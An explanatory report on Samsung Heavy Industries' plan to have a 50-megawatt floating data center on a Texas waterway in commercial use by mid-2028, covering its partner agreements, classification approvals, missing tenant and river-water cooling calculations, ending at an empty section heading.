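# Samsung's plan to launch a floating data center by 2028

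## What Samsung said and what a floating data center is

A floating data center (FDC) is a data center on a moored barge or other floating hull, in a river, a port or the sea. Samsung Heavy Industries (SHI), the shipbuilding company of South Korea's Samsung group, has designed a 50-megawatt FDC and aims to have it in commercial use by 2028. By the start of December 2026, SHI had nearly finished the basic design for a first project on a Texas waterway, according to the interview extracts in Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026). SHI had no construction contract, and Mousterian, the Dallas developer that would run the facility, had not yet signed a tenant.

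### The July 2026 reports

The plan reached a wide English-speaking audience around July 7, 2026, with TechRadar's *Samsung says it will launch a floating data center by 2028*. Citing Seoul Economic Daily, a Korean business newspaper, TechRadar wrote that SHI wanted to commercialize floating data centers as early as the second quarter of 2028 and to secure orders before installing any. Stuff, a technology site, credited the same newspaper and TradeWinds, which covers shipping. The date is based on a statement, quoted by Stuff, that the company was "pursuing multiple feasible projects" toward the goal of "commercializing the FDC by the second quarter of 2028". Neither TechRadar nor Stuff names an SHI official as the source of the date.

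Both do quote SHI's chief executive, Sung-an Choi, but his remark that floating data centers are "a major new opportunity" for shipbuilders was about SHI's partnerships. It comes from Samsung Heavy Industries' *SHI Expands Global Partnerships for Floating Data Center Business* (2026), a press release of June 3. SHI had signed a memorandum of understanding (a statement of intent to cooperate, usually not binding) with the Greek shipping group Capital and Britain's Lloyd's Register at Posidonia, a shipping exhibition in Athens. The release gives no date for a first floating data center. TechRadar ended its account of the plan with Choi's words, so a reader could easily mistake a month-old comment on partners for a comment on the launch.

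The design also predates July. SHI presented it in April at DCW 2026, a data center trade event in Washington, according to Samsung Heavy Industries' *SHI Seeks Entry into the U.S. Market with Floating Data Centers* (2026).

### Which Samsung

The Samsung company behind the plan is a shipbuilder. It is separate from Samsung Electronics, which makes phones and memory chips, and has its own publicly traded shares, according to UN Global Compact's *Company Information*. Some of the July coverage was unclear about which Samsung company was involved. GMX's *Samsung planning floating data centre by 2028* called it "the tech giant", and the data center site Baxtel filed *Samsung Targets Q2 2028 Launch for Floating Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) under Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company. Lloyd's Register is a classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures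 and certifies that they meet them, though the Baxtel story calls it a financial services firm.

SHI builds ships and large offshore plants, many of them for the gas industry, and is spending about 8.6 billion won on a larger offshore design center in Busan, according to Busan Metropolitan City. JPT's *Samsung Launches Coral North FLNG Hull* reports that SHI built the hull of Coral North at its Geoje yard for the Italian energy company Eni. Coral North is a floating plant that will make liquefied natural gas (LNG) off Mozambique by cooling natural gas to about minus 162°C. The whole project will cost $7.2 billion. A vessel like that packs heavy machinery, power generation and fuel storage into one hull, so a barge with computers, generators and gas tanks is fairly close to SHI's ordinary work. But the company has not housed and cooled tens of megawatts of servers for a paying customer before.

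### When in 2028, and what "launch" means

Reports differ on when in 2028 SHI plans to launch the data center. TechRadar, Stuff and Oladimeji gave the second quarter. Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) gave the first half, citing a Seoul Economic Daily report of August 4. Both periods end in June, so the deadline is the same.

Only DoNews' *三星重工业计划2028年下半年商用首艘浮动数据中心* (2026), a short Chinese item that dates SHI's announcement to July 4, puts commercial use in the second half of 2028. The page carries a notice that an AI model generated the text. Mid-2028 is the more credible date, but it has fewer independent sources than headlines, because most of the headlines trace back to one newspaper.

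*Samsung will schwimmendes Rechenzentrum bauen* (Halmenschlager, 2026), a German-language Austrian article dated December 1, draws on the same newspaper but reports a vaguer promise of completion "within two years." That means mid-2028 if counted from July 2026, or December 2028 if counted from the article's date. The article presents the timetable as new, but it describes the same barge as the July reports, and the agreement with Capital and Lloyd's Register that it calls recent dates from June.

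"Launch" is harder to interpret than the quarter. In a shipyard, launching a vessel means putting its hull in the water for the first time, and much work may remain. SHI and Eni announced the launch of Coral North's hull on January 16, 2026, and they expect the first gas in the second quarter of 2028, more than two years later. In the computer business, a launch usually means that a service opens to customers. It can also mean the start of a sales campaign, and Oladimeji's version slightly suggests this meaning, since it has SHI securing customer orders by the launch date.

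The passage that Stuff quotes uses "commercializing", which fits the opening of a service better than the launch of a hull. 이 (2026), in *배에서 전기 만들고 바다에 서버 띄운다···조선업계 AI 틈새 공략*, an August article on the Korean site Newsway, put commercialization in 2028, after SHI has checked the power supply and the servers, and Halmenschlager wrote of a finished facility. So the target is best understood as a first unit ready for commercial use by about June 2028. No outlet reported a promise that a tenant's computers would be running by then. Coral North, a gas plant due to start work in the same quarter, gives some idea of how tight the schedule is. Its hull was already afloat six months before the July reports, and at the time of those reports the data center barge had no buyer. A server barge is much simpler than a gas plant, though, and should need far less time between launch and use.

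SHI had earlier set 2028 as its target for commercializing a floating nuclear power station, according to World Nuclear News' *Samsung completes design of CMSR Power Barge*. The barge would carry two to eight reactors of 100 megawatts each. SHI argued for it much as it argues for the data center, saying it would be easier to site than a plant on land and would take about two years to build. SHI's commercialization years are development goals, which it can set well before anyone has placed an order.

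### What 50 megawatts buys

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. Users connect to it over fiber-optic cable, so it can be far away from them, on land or on water. The building's main purpose is to supply the computers with steady electricity and remove their heat.

AI makes both jobs harder. Training a large model, or answering millions of requests to one, requires specialized chips to do an enormous number of multiplications in parallel, and the chips have to sit close together to exchange results quickly. A cabinet of ordinary servers might draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while one holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws around 120. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, and according to Converge Digest's *Samsung Heavy Industries Envisions Floating Data Centers*, dense AI clusters are outgrowing traditional air cooling.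 Operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips instead, and a data center beside a river or the sea can transfer the heat from that liquid into the water.

Engineers describe the size of a data center by its IT capacity, the electrical power available to the computers themselves. Cooling and electrical losses come on top. The ratio between the two is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total electricity use ÷ electricity used by the computers

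A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the power reached the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, for example, 50 megawatts of IT capacity needs a supply of 60 megawatts. If the 50 megawatts is instead the total supply, about 42 megawatts are left for computing.

It is unclear whether SHI's capacity figures refer to computing load or grid supply. Voltgrid News points out that accounts of the Texas project, which could comprise two 50-megawatt units, do not specify this. At a PUE of 1.2, the two units would need a 120-megawatt connection if the figure is computing load and a 100-megawatt connection if it is grid supply. In the second case, tenants, who pay for computing, would get a sixth less of it.

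If the 50 megawatts is IT capacity, it would run about 400 of the Blackwell cabinets, or some 30,000 chips. Running continuously, they would use 438 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. All of that electricity would turn to heat inside a single hull, as much as 50,000 one-kilowatt room heaters would produce running day and night.

This is large for a data center on or under water. The underwater installation that the Chinese company HiCloud recently opened has 24 megawatts, and Oladimeji lists a floating center that the Singaporean company Keppel is developing at 25 megawatts. But it is modest for the AI industry. The largest AI campuses that American companies were building in 2026 run to a gigawatt or more, at least twenty times the barge's capacity. 이 reports that SHI's competitor HD Hyundai Heavy Industries won two contracts in 2026 to supply power plants for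 American data centers, one of 684 megawatts and one of a gigawatt. Even Samsung SDS's new data center on land in Gumi, South Korea, will start at 60 megawatts, with room to grow to 120.

The likely customers are hyperscalers, companies such as Google or Microsoft that run or rent out computing on a very large scale, and one 50-megawatt barge would be a small addition for any of them. SHI and its partner, Mousterian, seem to agree. SHI has a design for a 200-megawatt version, and the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, announced an early approval for it in August (ABS, 2026). Mousterian has promised 1.5 gigawatts within 36 months, according to the title of TechRadar's *Samsung showcases massive floating data center ship model*, which would require thirty 50-megawatt barges.

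### The design in outline

The Next Web's *Squeezed on land, Samsung wants to put data centres out to sea* (2026) describes the July design. SHI would build a new 50-megawatt barge instead of converting an old ship. The barge would hold a server hall, its own power generation and LNG tanks to fuel it. The first model, called "nearshore", would sit close to the coast and take some of its electricity from the grid on land. A later offshore model would sit far out and generate all its own electricity.

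Reports differ on how much the barge will rely on power from shore. The Next Web reported that the first barge would draw "some" power from the grid, while TechRadar wrote that the first installations would rely mainly on electricity from shore. Earlier, in May, ABS (2026) relayed SHI's statement that the design included its own generating system to minimize reliance on onshore electricity. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro* described a choice between a cable from shore and solid oxide fuel cells, high-temperature devices that turn gas into electricity without burning it in an engine. The July reports do not explain why a barge that runs mostly on shore power needs generators and LNG tanks. They might be for backup or for later models.

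Servers on a hull also face hazards that servers in a building on land do not. SHI's June release lists vibration, tilting, salty air and rapid swings in humidity, any of which can shorten a server's life. The company plans to develop systems to hold the barge in position and barriers to keep out salt and damp. The American server maker Supermicro has agreed to test its machines in river and marine conditions.

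Floating data centers differ from underwater ones, though news stories often group them together. On a barge, the computers stand in a dry hall above the waterline, and technicians can walk in to replace failed parts. HiCloud's servers sit in sealed modules beneath the sea, where the water cools them passively. Microsoft tested sealed capsules off Scotland and California in its Project Natick, then dropped the idea as a commercial product. Results from sealed modules are therefore of little use for predicting how staff would maintain a barge. Closer comparisons are a small trial near Yokohama, with servers in shipping containers on a floating platform, and Keppel's four-story floating center in Singapore, due to open in 2028 (Fortune, 2026).

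### Why builders look to water

Data centers need large plots of land, and 김 (2026), in *땅 대신 바다로 가는 AI 데이터센터···K-조선, 해양플랜트 승부수*, also on Newsway, traces the Korean shipbuilders' interest in floating ones to the difficulty of securing sites and power, above all in the United States. 이 reports that American grid operators cannot extend their lines as fast as developers put up data centers, so some developers generate electricity on or near the site instead of waiting for a connection. Many data centers on land also evaporate fresh water to shed heat, whereas a barge can use the river or sea around it, which should make cooling cheaper. Data centers have also become a political issue in several countries, and Bloomberg, in the passages that Slashdot reproduces, suggests that floating ones may meet less resistance. Avoiding the wait for a grid connection is the least secure of these four advantages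 for SHI's first model, because a barge that takes its electricity from shore needs a connection just as a building does, and the Texas project would have one.

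## The contracts and certificates behind the plan

Between October 2025 and August 2026, SHI signed or received about a dozen agreements and certificates for floating data centers. As far as the companies have disclosed, none requires anyone to build or pay for a barge. The closest to a firm commitment is an engineering contract of July 22, 2026, under which SHI and Mousterian are designing their first facility together. The companies have published press releases but not the agreements, so outsiders do not know the prices, deadlines or exit clauses.

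### The letter of intent with OpenAI

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI announced a letter of intent with four Samsung companies: SHI, Samsung Electronics, Samsung SDS and Samsung C&T, the group's construction and trading company. Such a letter states that companies hope to do business, but normally doesn't oblige them to. According to Samsung (2025), SHI and Samsung C&T would work with OpenAI on data centers, concentrating on developing floating ones together. They would also look into floating power plants and control centers. Much of the letter concerned other business, such as memory chips for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program.

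OpenAI (2025) described the arrangement more cautiously on the same day, as an agreement with SHI, Samsung C&T and Samsung SDS "to assess opportunities for additional data center capacity in the country", meaning South Korea. It did not mention floating data centers. A barge in a Korean port would fit both accounts. But OpenAI is the possible customer, so its description is the better guide to what it agreed to consider, and that description does not cover a barge in Texas. Neither company gave a capacity, site, price or date for anything SHI might build.

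Some later coverage read much more into the letter. TechRadar's *Samsung showcases massive floating data center ship model* said SHI's design was specifically meant for future versions of systems like ChatGPT, but the only agreement with OpenAI it cites is this letter.

### What an approval in principle establishes

In April 2026, SHI received approvals in principle for its 50-megawatt barge from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) and Lloyd's Register at the DCW trade event in Washington. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy Industries Launches Offshore Data Centers to Target Global Market* specifies that the approvals were for the "conceptual design". ABS (2026) announced its certificate on May 14 and said it had reviewed the design against its class requirements.

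An approval in principle is a classification society's early opinion of a concept. The designer submits outline drawings and describes how the vessel will work, and the society's engineers look for anything that would rule out certification later. According to Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle*, a client who passes gets a statement that there are no major obstacles, but the approval is "not a guarantee" that the design will obtain regulatory approval.

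ABS may also add requirements later if it treats the floating data center as a novel concept. According to ABS's *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2023), a vessel is a novel concept if new technology appreciably changes its function or risks in a use that the marine industry has not yet proven. A barge that holds 50 megawatts of servers seems to fit that description.

The April certificates are evidence that two experienced societies saw no fundamental flaw in the concept as a floating structure. This matters because a design that neither society could certify would be very hard to insure or finance. The certificates do not show what the barge would cost, how reliably the servers would run or whether anyone may moor it in a particular river. They are also partly a marketing tool. Lloyd's Register tells clients that an approval in principle will give stakeholders confidence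 in their investment, and ABS advertises its services for offshore data centers in similar terms.

Approvals of this kind can come very early in a project. World Nuclear News' *Korean-US partnership for floating SMR platform* reports that ABS gave SHI one in December 2025 for a floating nuclear power platform with two small reactors. That approval did not mean the platform was about to open.

The term is easy to misread. TechSpot's June 2026 headline, *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships, and it's already got regulatory approval*, is wrong on both counts. SHI was not building a floating data center at the time, and a classification society's opinion of a concept is not a regulator's permission. As of December 1, Voltgrid News still listed site approvals among the things the Texas project needed.

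### The April memoranda and the division of roles

SHI signed two memoranda of understanding at the same event. One was with ABB, a Swiss maker of electrical and automation equipment, to develop floating data centers in the United States. SHI gave no details about ABB's role. Its release names ABB correctly in the subheading but misprints the name as "ABS" in the main text, which could lead readers to think that the society certifying the barge was also a business partner.

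The memorandum with Mousterian matters more because it sets out who does what. Mousterian would lead development by finding sites and tenants and managing each project through to delivery. SHI would engineer, build and deliver the barges, according to Mousterian Corporation (2026). Kim Kyung-hee, the head of SHI's future business division, later told Bloomberg that Mousterian would also operate the Texas facility.

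This leaves SHI with familiar work, and SHI is responsible if the barge is late or does not meet its specification. Mousterian has to do nearly everything that must happen before SHI gets an order. Mousterian's chief executive, Min Suh, listed SHI's "balance sheet" among the shipbuilder's strengths, but the announced roles do not include any investment by SHI.

Mousterian is a start-up that worked without publicity until it announced the memorandum, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas Startup Mousterian Inks Deal for Its First U.S. Floating Data Center*. Suh founded it with Chase Ott-Wick, who had worked on a floating data center at Nautilus Data Technologies. Mousterian calls the Nautilus facility the world's first operational floating data center, while Dallas Innovates calls it a prototype. At least one founder therefore has rare and relevant experience, but Dallas Innovates mentions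 no project that Mousterian itself has completed, only a site under development in Houston.

The Texas project would supply 100 of the 1,500 megawatts that Mousterian has promised within three years, if both possible units were built.

### The June agreements

SHI announced three more agreements on June 3, 2026. The one with Supermicro, signed in Taipei on June 1, is a joint development project. SHI is to protect the servers from the conditions on the water, and Supermicro is to test them. The announcement does not commit SHI to buying Supermicro's servers, and SHI may never get to choose the servers because hyperscalers usually select their own.

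Samsung Heavy Industries (SHI) signed the memorandum with Lloyd's Register and the shipping group Capital a day later in Athens. SHI took on technology and construction, and assigned "project sourcing and investment activities" to Capital and rules and regulations to Lloyd's Register. If Capital invested, SHI would have both funding and a partner used to ordering expensive vessels from shipyards.

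Capital's account is narrower. Capital Clean Energy Carriers (2026), the group company that signed the memorandum, described it as covering a joint project on a floating data center design and did not mention investing in one. Its chief executive, Jerry Kalogiratos, spoke of "exploring new opportunities". As with the OpenAI letter, the Samsung side described a more specific role for its partner than the partner did.

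Capital Clean Energy Carriers also wrote that Lloyd's Register had confirmed the feasibility of SHI's design, including its structure, safety and onboard power generation. Feasibility has a limited meaning here, and neither Lloyd's Register nor ABS was endorsing the barge as an investment. ABS's *Novel Concepts and New Technologies* lists validating the feasibility of a new concept as the purpose of an approval in principle, with class approval as a later step.

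SHI's third June agreement was a memorandum with LR Advisory, the consulting arm of Lloyd's Register, to study whether floating data centers would be profitable. LR Advisory is to analyze the North American data center market and work on economic models and a business case. The agreement came about five weeks before newspapers reported that SHI would have a floating data center in commercial use by 2028, which suggests that SHI set the date before it had a finished business case. Companies often study a market while they develop a product for it, so this is no sign of trouble.

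Voltgrid News mentions one further memorandum, with the Japanese fuel cell company Morimura, on solid oxide fuel cells for ships and floating data centers.

### The engineering contract

SHI and Mousterian signed their engineering contract at a ceremony on July 22, and Mousterian Corporation (2026) announced it on August 3. It covers three stages of design, according to the text of the announcement in Pipeline's *M3, Samsung to Partner on First US Floating Data Center* (2026):

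- Basic design settles the barge's size and layout and the capacity of its main systems.
- Detailed engineering works out the individual parts, down to the thickness of a steel plate or the route of a cable.
- Production design turns the result into the drawings and instructions that a yard's workers follow when they cut steel and install equipment.

Mousterian called this the "first definitive project agreement" between the two companies. It goes further than the April memorandum because it requires paid engineering work. The announcement does not include the price or who will pay it. Design costs far less than construction, so either company could probably withdraw at a modest loss.

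Construction would need a separate engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contract, which the two companies "intend to execute" by the time they finish the engineering. Dallas Innovates instead reported that they would sign it during or after the engineering work. The original wording is more plausible because a shipyard would have little reason to complete thousands of production drawings for a barge that nobody had ordered.

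Suh said that the contract moved the partnership "from intent to execution". The design work has reached execution, but the companies have so far announced only an intention to build the barge.

The July agreement covers production design, which is paperwork rather than construction. *Texas may get world's largest floating data center*, a Newsweek article of December 2 (Giella, 2026), incorrectly describes it as a deal to build a floating data center, covering "design, engineering and production".

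Accounts of the Texas project left unclear whether each unit's 50 megawatts referred to computing load or grid supply. The announcement describes it as "critical IT capacity", which means computing load, so two units would need a connection of more than 100 megawatts. The companies promise a very low power usage effectiveness (PUE) but give no figure.

### ABS's August announcements and the steps to a class certificate

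The companies expect ABS to be the classification society for the project. On August 4, the day after Mousterian announced the engineering contract, ABS (2026) announced that it had agreed with SHI to review the 50-megawatt design against its own rules and the regulations of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. It also gave SHI an approval in principle for the 200-megawatt version.

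ABS had agreed to examine the designs for the smaller barge, but by early December it had not announced a result. Giella wrote incorrectly that ABS had "approved designs" for this barge in August. The larger barge is further behind, with only an approval in principle and no announced project.

A vessel normally goes through four steps with its classification society:

1. **Approval in principle.** The society finds that the concept could meet its rules.
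2. **Design approval.** The society's engineers check the actual drawings and calculations, for example for the strength of the hull, its stability, its fire protection and its electrical systems. They send back whatever falls short, and the designer revises it.
3. **Survey during construction.** Surveyors visit the yard to check that the steel, the welds and the equipment match the approved drawings, and they attend the tests.
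4. **Class certificate.** The society certifies the finished vessel and then inspects it at regular intervals for as long as it stays in class.

The 50-megawatt barge has completed the first step and started on the second. ABS can do much of the design review without a tenant or a construction contract. The last two steps depend on an order because ABS needs a hull to survey.

A class certificate would be important to insurers and lenders, who generally want one before they take on a vessel. It would be much less useful to a tenant as evidence about the data center inside, because a vessel can be seaworthy while its servers are offline. The tenant would want separate evidence that power and cooling stay on without interruption.

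The caption to ABS's photograph in the August announcement names four employees of SHI's "FDC Business Team", a small sign that SHI takes floating data centers seriously. SHI has also been willing to spend money on design and certification before it has a customer.

### The steps to a construction order

Mousterian is responsible for most of the project's remaining commercial steps. The next step after the memorandum and the engineering contract is a lease, under which a hyperscaler would rent the computing space, typically for many years. The rent would pay for the barge. Financing follows the lease because lenders are reluctant to fund a data center until a tenant with good credit has committed to renting it. Mousterian is a start-up that presumably cannot buy a 50-megawatt barge with its own funds, so a lease is close to indispensable.

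With a lease and financing in place, the buyer could sign the EPC contract, which would require SHI to deliver a barge to an agreed specification by an agreed date. Shipyards usually collect payment in installments as the work advances, so the buyer would start paying large sums at this stage. The companies have not said who the buyer would be. It could be Mousterian, an investor or a company set up for the purpose.

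Delivery is the last step. SHI would hand over the barge, and crews would moor it in Texas, connect it to the grid and fiber-optic cables, and test it with the tenant's computers.

The order can vary. Developers sometimes negotiate a lease, a loan and a construction contract at the same time and sign them within days of each other, because each party wants to see that the others are committed. For example, a tenant wants a reliable delivery date before it signs a lease, and only a shipyard with a finished design can provide one. The main commercial use of the engineering contract is probably to give Mousterian a specific barge to offer, with a capacity and eventually a price.

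The table shows where the 50-megawatt project stood at the start of December 2026.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| **Commercial** | |
| Memorandum of understanding | Announced in April 2026 |
| Engineering contract | Signed on July 22, 2026; basic design nearly complete |
| Tenant lease | No signed tenant |
| Financing | None announced |
| EPC contract | Intended, no date given |
| Delivery | Commercial use targeted for mid-2028 |
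| **Technical** | |
| Approval in principle | Received in April 2026 from ABS and Lloyd's Register |
| Design approval | ABS agreed in August 2026 to review the design; no result announced |
| Survey during construction | Cannot start without construction |
| Class certificate | Follows completion |

### The November interview and the missing tenant

Kim gave the most recent first-hand account in an interview Bloomberg published on November 30, 2026. According to the extracts in Slashdot, Kim described the potential tenant as a major American hyperscaler but did not name it. The project "could comprise" two 50-megawatt units, so its size is not final. Kim said SHI would secure the order only if Mousterian reached an agreement with a tenant.

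Voltgrid News, which also drew on the Japan Times and the Korean outlet E-Daily, reported that SHI had not named the river or given a value or date for the order. Two days later, Giella reported that SHI was still waiting for Mousterian to find a tenant.

Kim also said that SHI had met separately with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google to understand their requirements and build them into the design. Giella described the meetings as a conversation about "becoming tenants", which goes further than the Bloomberg extracts. Voltgrid News, citing E-Daily, pointed out that such meetings do not make any of the four companies the tenant. The unnamed hyperscaler could be one of them or another company.

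The meetings still have value because they show that four of the most important companies in AI were willing to tell a shipbuilder what they would need, and SHI could use the advice. Kim said the most important thing was to "capture hyperscalers' requirements early" and reflect them in the design. A company's preferred chips determine how much power each cabinet draws, how much it weighs and how warm the cooling water can be, all of which affect the hull's layout.

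SHI has nearly finished the basic design without a signed tenant. If the eventual customer wants something different, SHI and Mousterian may have to redo part of it, and ABS may have to review the changes. The longer the lease takes, the more detailed engineering the two companies will have to either postpone or base on assumptions about the customer.

The schedule leaves limited time for Mousterian to find a tenant and for the buyer to secure the money. There are 19 months from the start of December 2026 to the end of June 2028. Kim said SHI could supply a barge in as little as about 12 months, and the barge would then have to cross the Pacific and pass its tests in Texas. Even on SHI's estimate, the tenant and the money would have to be in place by about the spring of 2027.

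## Cooling 50 megawatts of servers with river or sea water

Cheaper cooling is the main advantage of floating data centers, according to the Bloomberg report that Slashdot quotes. Even a fairly small river can carry away the heat of a 50-megawatt barge, and the pumps need little electricity. But new AI data centers on land already use so little power for cooling that the river would probably save a tenant only a few percent. In Texas, the design also has to work in late summer, when rivers are warm and often low.

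### From the chip to the river

SHI and Mousterian have described their cooling system only in outline. In a liquid-cooled data center that uses outside water, the heat normally takes this route:

1. Coolant flows through a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels that presses against the chip, and picks up the chip's heat.
2. The warm coolant runs to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. There it passes its heat to a second loop of clean water and returns to the chips.
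3. The second loop carries the heat to the main heat exchangers, where thin metal plates separate the clean water from river or sea water.
4. Pumps draw the outside water in through a screen, push it past the plates and return it to the river a few degrees warmer.

The first two steps are already routine on land. 최 (2026), in *[르포] "수랭식으로 AIDC 전력 소비 13.9% 줄여"⋯'NHN 팩토리X 서울' 가보니*, describes them at a Seoul data center where the Korean company NHN Cloud runs 7,656 Nvidia B200 chips.

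Separate loops of coolant carry heat from the servers to the river or sea water through heat exchangers, so the outside water never reaches the servers. The channels in a cold plate are often well under a millimeter wide, and a little silt would block them. Salt water would also corrode the metal, and because it conducts electricity, a leak could destroy a cabinet. The drawback of the extra loops is that heat flows only from warmer to cooler material, so each exchanger needs a temperature difference of a few degrees, and the coolant at the chip is always warmer than the river.

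Operators would also have little time to fix a cooling fault. 최 reports that the chips slow themselves down above about 70°C. If the river pumps stopped while the servers ran at full load, a clean-water loop holding 200 cubic meters would warm by 10°C in less than three minutes, so the pumps need backup power just as the computers do.

### Salt, silt and mussels

The outside water causes damage at the intake and in the main heat exchangers. Seawater corrodes ordinary steel, so marine engineers often use titanium plates, which resist salt but cost more. River silt wears away metal where the water moves fast and settles where it moves slowly. Leaves and trash collect on the intake screens.

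Living things are harder to keep out. Barnacles grow in salt water, and zebra mussels have spread through a number of Texas lakes and rivers. The larvae of both are small enough to drift through a screen and settle in the pipes behind it. Bacteria form an insulating slime on the heat exchanger's plates. On an efficient, otherwise clean plate exchanger, a film a tenth of a millimeter thick could cut heat transfer by roughly 40 percent.

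Operators deal with this by installing spare exchangers, so that crews can open and clean one while the others run. They can also dose the water with chlorine, which kills growth but may leave traces in the water returned to the river.

The intake has to be large as well as clean, so that fish can escape it. They can usually swim away from a screen if the water enters at no more than about 15 centimeters a second. At that speed, a flow of 1.2 cubic meters a second needs 8 square meters of open screen, and the structure must be larger than that because the mesh takes up space.

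### How much water the barge needs

The flow follows from one equation:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

The specific heat of water is about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. If the barge returns its water 10°C warmer, then:

50,000 kilowatts ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 1,190 kilograms a second

Removing 50 megawatts of heat takes about 1.2 cubic meters of river water a second if the water warms by 10°C. That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in 35 minutes. If the water may warm by only 5°C, the barge needs about 2.4 cubic meters a second. The flow for seawater is almost the same. These figures cover only the computers. At a PUE of 1.1, pumps, transformers and other equipment would add as much as 5 megawatts of heat, which would increase the required flow by up to a tenth.

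The same equation gives the temperature rise of a river once the warm water has mixed with the whole flow. That rise doesn't depend on how much water the barge takes in, because the river receives the same heat either way.

| River flow (cubic meters a second) | Warming from one 50 MW unit | Warming from two units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4°C | 4.8°C |
| 12 | 1.0°C | 2.0°C |
| 50 | 0.24°C | 0.48°C |
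| 200 | 0.06°C | 0.12°C |

One barge would warm a river flowing at 50 cubic meters a second so little that detecting the change far downstream would require a good thermometer. In a drought, the river might fall to a tenth of that flow, and the barge would then warm it considerably.

Full mixing also takes distance. The water leaves the outlet 5 or 10°C warmer than the river and tends to spread along the surface because warm water is lighter. Water released 10°C warmer than the river is still 5°C warmer after mixing with an equal volume of river water, and it has to mix with nine times its own volume before the difference falls to 1°C. In a slow river, this may take hundreds of meters or more. Animals living near the outlet are therefore exposed to warmer water than the average downstream.

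Warm water holds less oxygen, and fish and bacteria consume oxygen faster as they warm up. Fresh water can hold about 7.6 milligrams of oxygen per liter at 30°C and about 6.9 at 35°C, a drop of roughly 8 percent. Kshetri (2026), in *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*, adds that acidity may also change and that many marine species depend on stable temperatures to breed, feed and migrate. The operators of two existing seawater-cooled sites report warming of about 1°C or less, but flow and mixing vary too much between locations to predict the effect in a Texas river from those figures.

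The best mooring for the hull may be a poor place to release heat. SHI wants sheltered water, such as a river or an area behind a breakwater, and sheltered water often moves slowly. In a basin with no through-flow, the heat can leave only from the surface. Assuming the surface loses about 35 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, one barge would eventually warm a basin of one square kilometer by about 1.4°C. A small harbor would warm much more. For cooling, a river is therefore a better site than an area behind a breakwater, provided that the river keeps flowing in August.

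### The same load with evaporative cooling

Many data centers on land get rid of heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. These systems are energy-efficient but raise concerns over fresh water, according to the University of Texas's Bureau of Economic Geology.

Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, nearly 60 times as much heat as warming it by 10°C. A cooling tower therefore needs far less water, but the water it uses for cooling evaporates. Removing 50 megawatts of heat this way evaporates about 21 kilograms a second, or 1,800 cubic meters a day, roughly what 1,600 American households use. The tower also has to drain and replace some of its water regularly, because evaporation leaves the minerals behind.

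If the cooling water warmed by 10°C, about 103,000 cubic meters of river water would pass through the barge each day, and nearly all of it would return to the river. Mousterian can fairly say that its barge would not use city water, but the river would still lose some water downstream because a warmer surface evaporates faster. If half the added heat left the river through evaporation, the extra loss would be about 900 cubic meters a day.

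A data center on land can also avoid using drinking water by sending its warm water through outdoor radiators with fans. The radiators evaporate no water, but they use more electricity and work badly on hot days. Texas has many hot days, so river water has a real advantage over radiators there.

### How much electricity the river saves

Cho Jin-kyun, a professor at Hanbat National University in South Korea, gave Bloomberg an estimate that Voltgrid News relays. With optimized cooling, he said, a data center could save "more than half" of its cooling power, or roughly 10 percent of all the electricity it uses. The two figures together imply how much of the electricity he thinks cooling takes:

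total saving = cooling's share of total power × fraction of cooling power saved

The estimate is consistent with a data center that uses slightly less than 20 percent of its electricity for cooling. More than half of that share would equal 10 percent of the total.

That is plausible for a conventional building, but high for a new AI facility. If cooling takes a fifth of the electricity, the computers get at most four-fifths, so the PUE is at least 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Revolve reports that Nordic data centers routinely average 1.1 to 1.2, helped by the cold air. Google, which also has data centers in much warmer places, reported a fleet average of 1.09 for 2024. Liquid-cooled AI buildings should reach similar figures, because they can use warmer water and run their chillers less.

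An older rule of thumb puts cooling at 40 percent of a data center's electricity. Winn puts it at about a third in *Startup's nuclear-inspired cooling system could make data centers more sustainable*, an article about a company that is developing cooling equipment. The table shows what halving the cooling power would save under each assumption. The last two rows treat all the electricity that does not reach the computers as cooling, so those savings are upper limits.

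| Assumption | Cooling's share of total power | PUE | Total saving if cooling power halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule of thumb | 40% | At least 1.67 | 20% |
| Winn's figure | 33% | At least 1.5 | 17% |
| Cho's estimate | 20% | At least 1.25 | 10% |
| Efficient facility | At most 17% | 1.2 | At most 8% |
| Very efficient facility | At most 9% | 1.1 | At most 4.5% |

Transformers and backup batteries also lose power, and cooling with river or sea water doesn't reduce those losses. If they account for 4 of the 10 points of overhead at a PUE of 1.1, halving the cooling power saves less than 3 percent of total power. A reasonable guess is that SHI's barge would save 3 to 6 percent compared with a good new building, while Cho's 10 percent is more likely compared with an average one.

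Some of the savings in such comparisons come from liquid cooling rather than the river. Lee Il-jun, who heads a technology division at NHN Cloud, told 최 that in a data center in an ordinary Seoul building, a server that draws 14.3 kilowatts with air cooling draws 12.3 with liquid, about 14 percent less. PUE largely excludes this saving because a server's internal fans count as computing load. ABS lists liquid cooling and an outside source of cool water as separate ways to improve efficiency. SHI's barge would have both, but a competing building on land could also have liquid cooling.

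River water is still worth using, because pumping 1.2 cubic meters a second through the screens, pipes and exchangers might take only about 160 kilowatts, or a third of a percent of the computing load. This estimate assumes that their resistance equals lifting the water 10 meters. A barge also avoids the uphill pumping that a building on a high bank may need, because it floats at the level of its water supply.

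At a PUE of 1.1, halving the cooling power frees at most 2.5 megawatts. That would run about 20 more 120-kilowatt Blackwell cabinets, in addition to the 400 the barge could hold. A company short of electricity would welcome them but would be unlikely to choose a barge for that reason alone. The main reasons for floating would have to be speed and access to power.

### What "zero process discharge" can mean

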